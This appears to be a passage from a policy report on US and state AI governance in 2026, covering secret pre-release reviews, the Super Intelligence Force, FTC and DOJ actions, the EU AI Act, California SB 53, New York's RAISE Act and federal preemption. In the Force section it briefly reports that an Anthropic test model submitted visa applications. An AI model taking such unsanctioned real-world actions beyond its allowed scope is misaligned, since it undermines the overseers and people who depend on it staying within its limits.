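The administration finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

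Some secrecy is reasonable, since published hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass them. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the threshold for a review. Export-control rules have long worked this way, with public limits on things such as encryption strength.

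That summer the government also showed it could stop a model by other means. De Mooy describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. De Mooy suspects that the developers cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more.

Ordinary testing agreements give the government much less power than the European Commission has over the same models.

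| Authority | Access to a model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI) | By agreement | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | None |
| Review under the June order | If the developer volunteers | None under the order |
| European Commission | Can demand it | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California | None; receives incident reports | None; can seek fines |

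### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

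Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules.

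Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on carrying out the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders then told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

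The Force can only recommend and coordinate, although this warning sounds like a regulator's. It can propose a bill, suggest that an agency write a rule or ask companies for information. A president can't give such a group powers that Congress hasn't granted, so the Force can't fine a developer for reporting late or stop it from releasing a model. Some members have legal powers in their regular jobs, which gives their requests more weight.

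The Force had not published its recommendations by early December. When members met the companies on December 3 to discuss the accord, they repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Investigations under existing law

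The FTC's inquiry into AI companies could have more direct consequences, although it relies on consumer law much older than the companies' models. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC could then bring a deception case, but it can't require every developer to test its models before release.

Ferguson oversees the inquiry while helping to lead the Force, which works with some of the companies to carry out the accord. He has also warned that large companies might use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. That is a sensible concern for an antitrust official, but it also makes him unlikely to advocate new safety laws.

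On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The department's lawyers may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges, which could slow them down, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation".

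Congress is likely to hold many more hearings in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, which is also why Congress resisted the 9/11 Commission's proposals to reform congressional oversight of intelligence.

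A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it may learn less than a committee could about incidents that companies don't want to discuss.

### Laws that codify voluntary practice

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

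The EU's code of practice gives companies one way to comply with its AI law. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to write a safety framework and usually to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the law.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, as 16 companies had promised to do at Seoul in 2024. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A company can weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

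| Law | Main practices it makes binding | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
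| New York RAISE Act | Publishing a safety framework; reporting incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe the EU $1.5 billion in fines, but only $1 million for a violation in California. New York's legislature originally voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the law in December 2025.

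Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois has gone further than California by requiring safety audits. The firm also describes new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This process could supply the auditor qualifications that the accord lacks.

### Federal bills and state law

Congress has argued more over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, than over any particular safety requirement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

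In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its original act with a weaker one in May.

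Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, is narrower. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed turning this limit into "floor preemption" on November 19. States could then keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. She may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

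Industry groups want one national standard because complying with many state laws is expensive, especially for small companies. This argument is weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for AI rules in general, since few small companies could afford to train the large models it covers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a long freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

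Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

### Delay or preparation

The June order, the accord and the Force have each given the administration something to offer in place of a law. Trump announced the Force a month before the midterm elections and set its deadline for three months after them, which fits the theory that governments use such bodies to delay. But 120 days is short for an inquiry, and the administration opposed AI safety laws before it created any of these alternatives.

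In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill by Fiefia was "unfixable". The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such direct opposition probably did more to prevent legislation than the voluntary steps. The accord doesn't seem to have satisfied the public either. In an NBC exit poll five weeks later, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, although the question combined safety with complaints about construction.

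There is better evidence that voluntary and advisory work helped states legislate. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most powerful models, and asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which includes all three. Companies had already written safety frameworks, so legislators could require them and the companies would find it hard to call the requirement impractical.

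However, SB 53 leaves out the audits that SB 1047 would have required and lets each company set its own risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did. The expert group and the voluntary frameworks thus made it easier to pass a law, but the law was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed.
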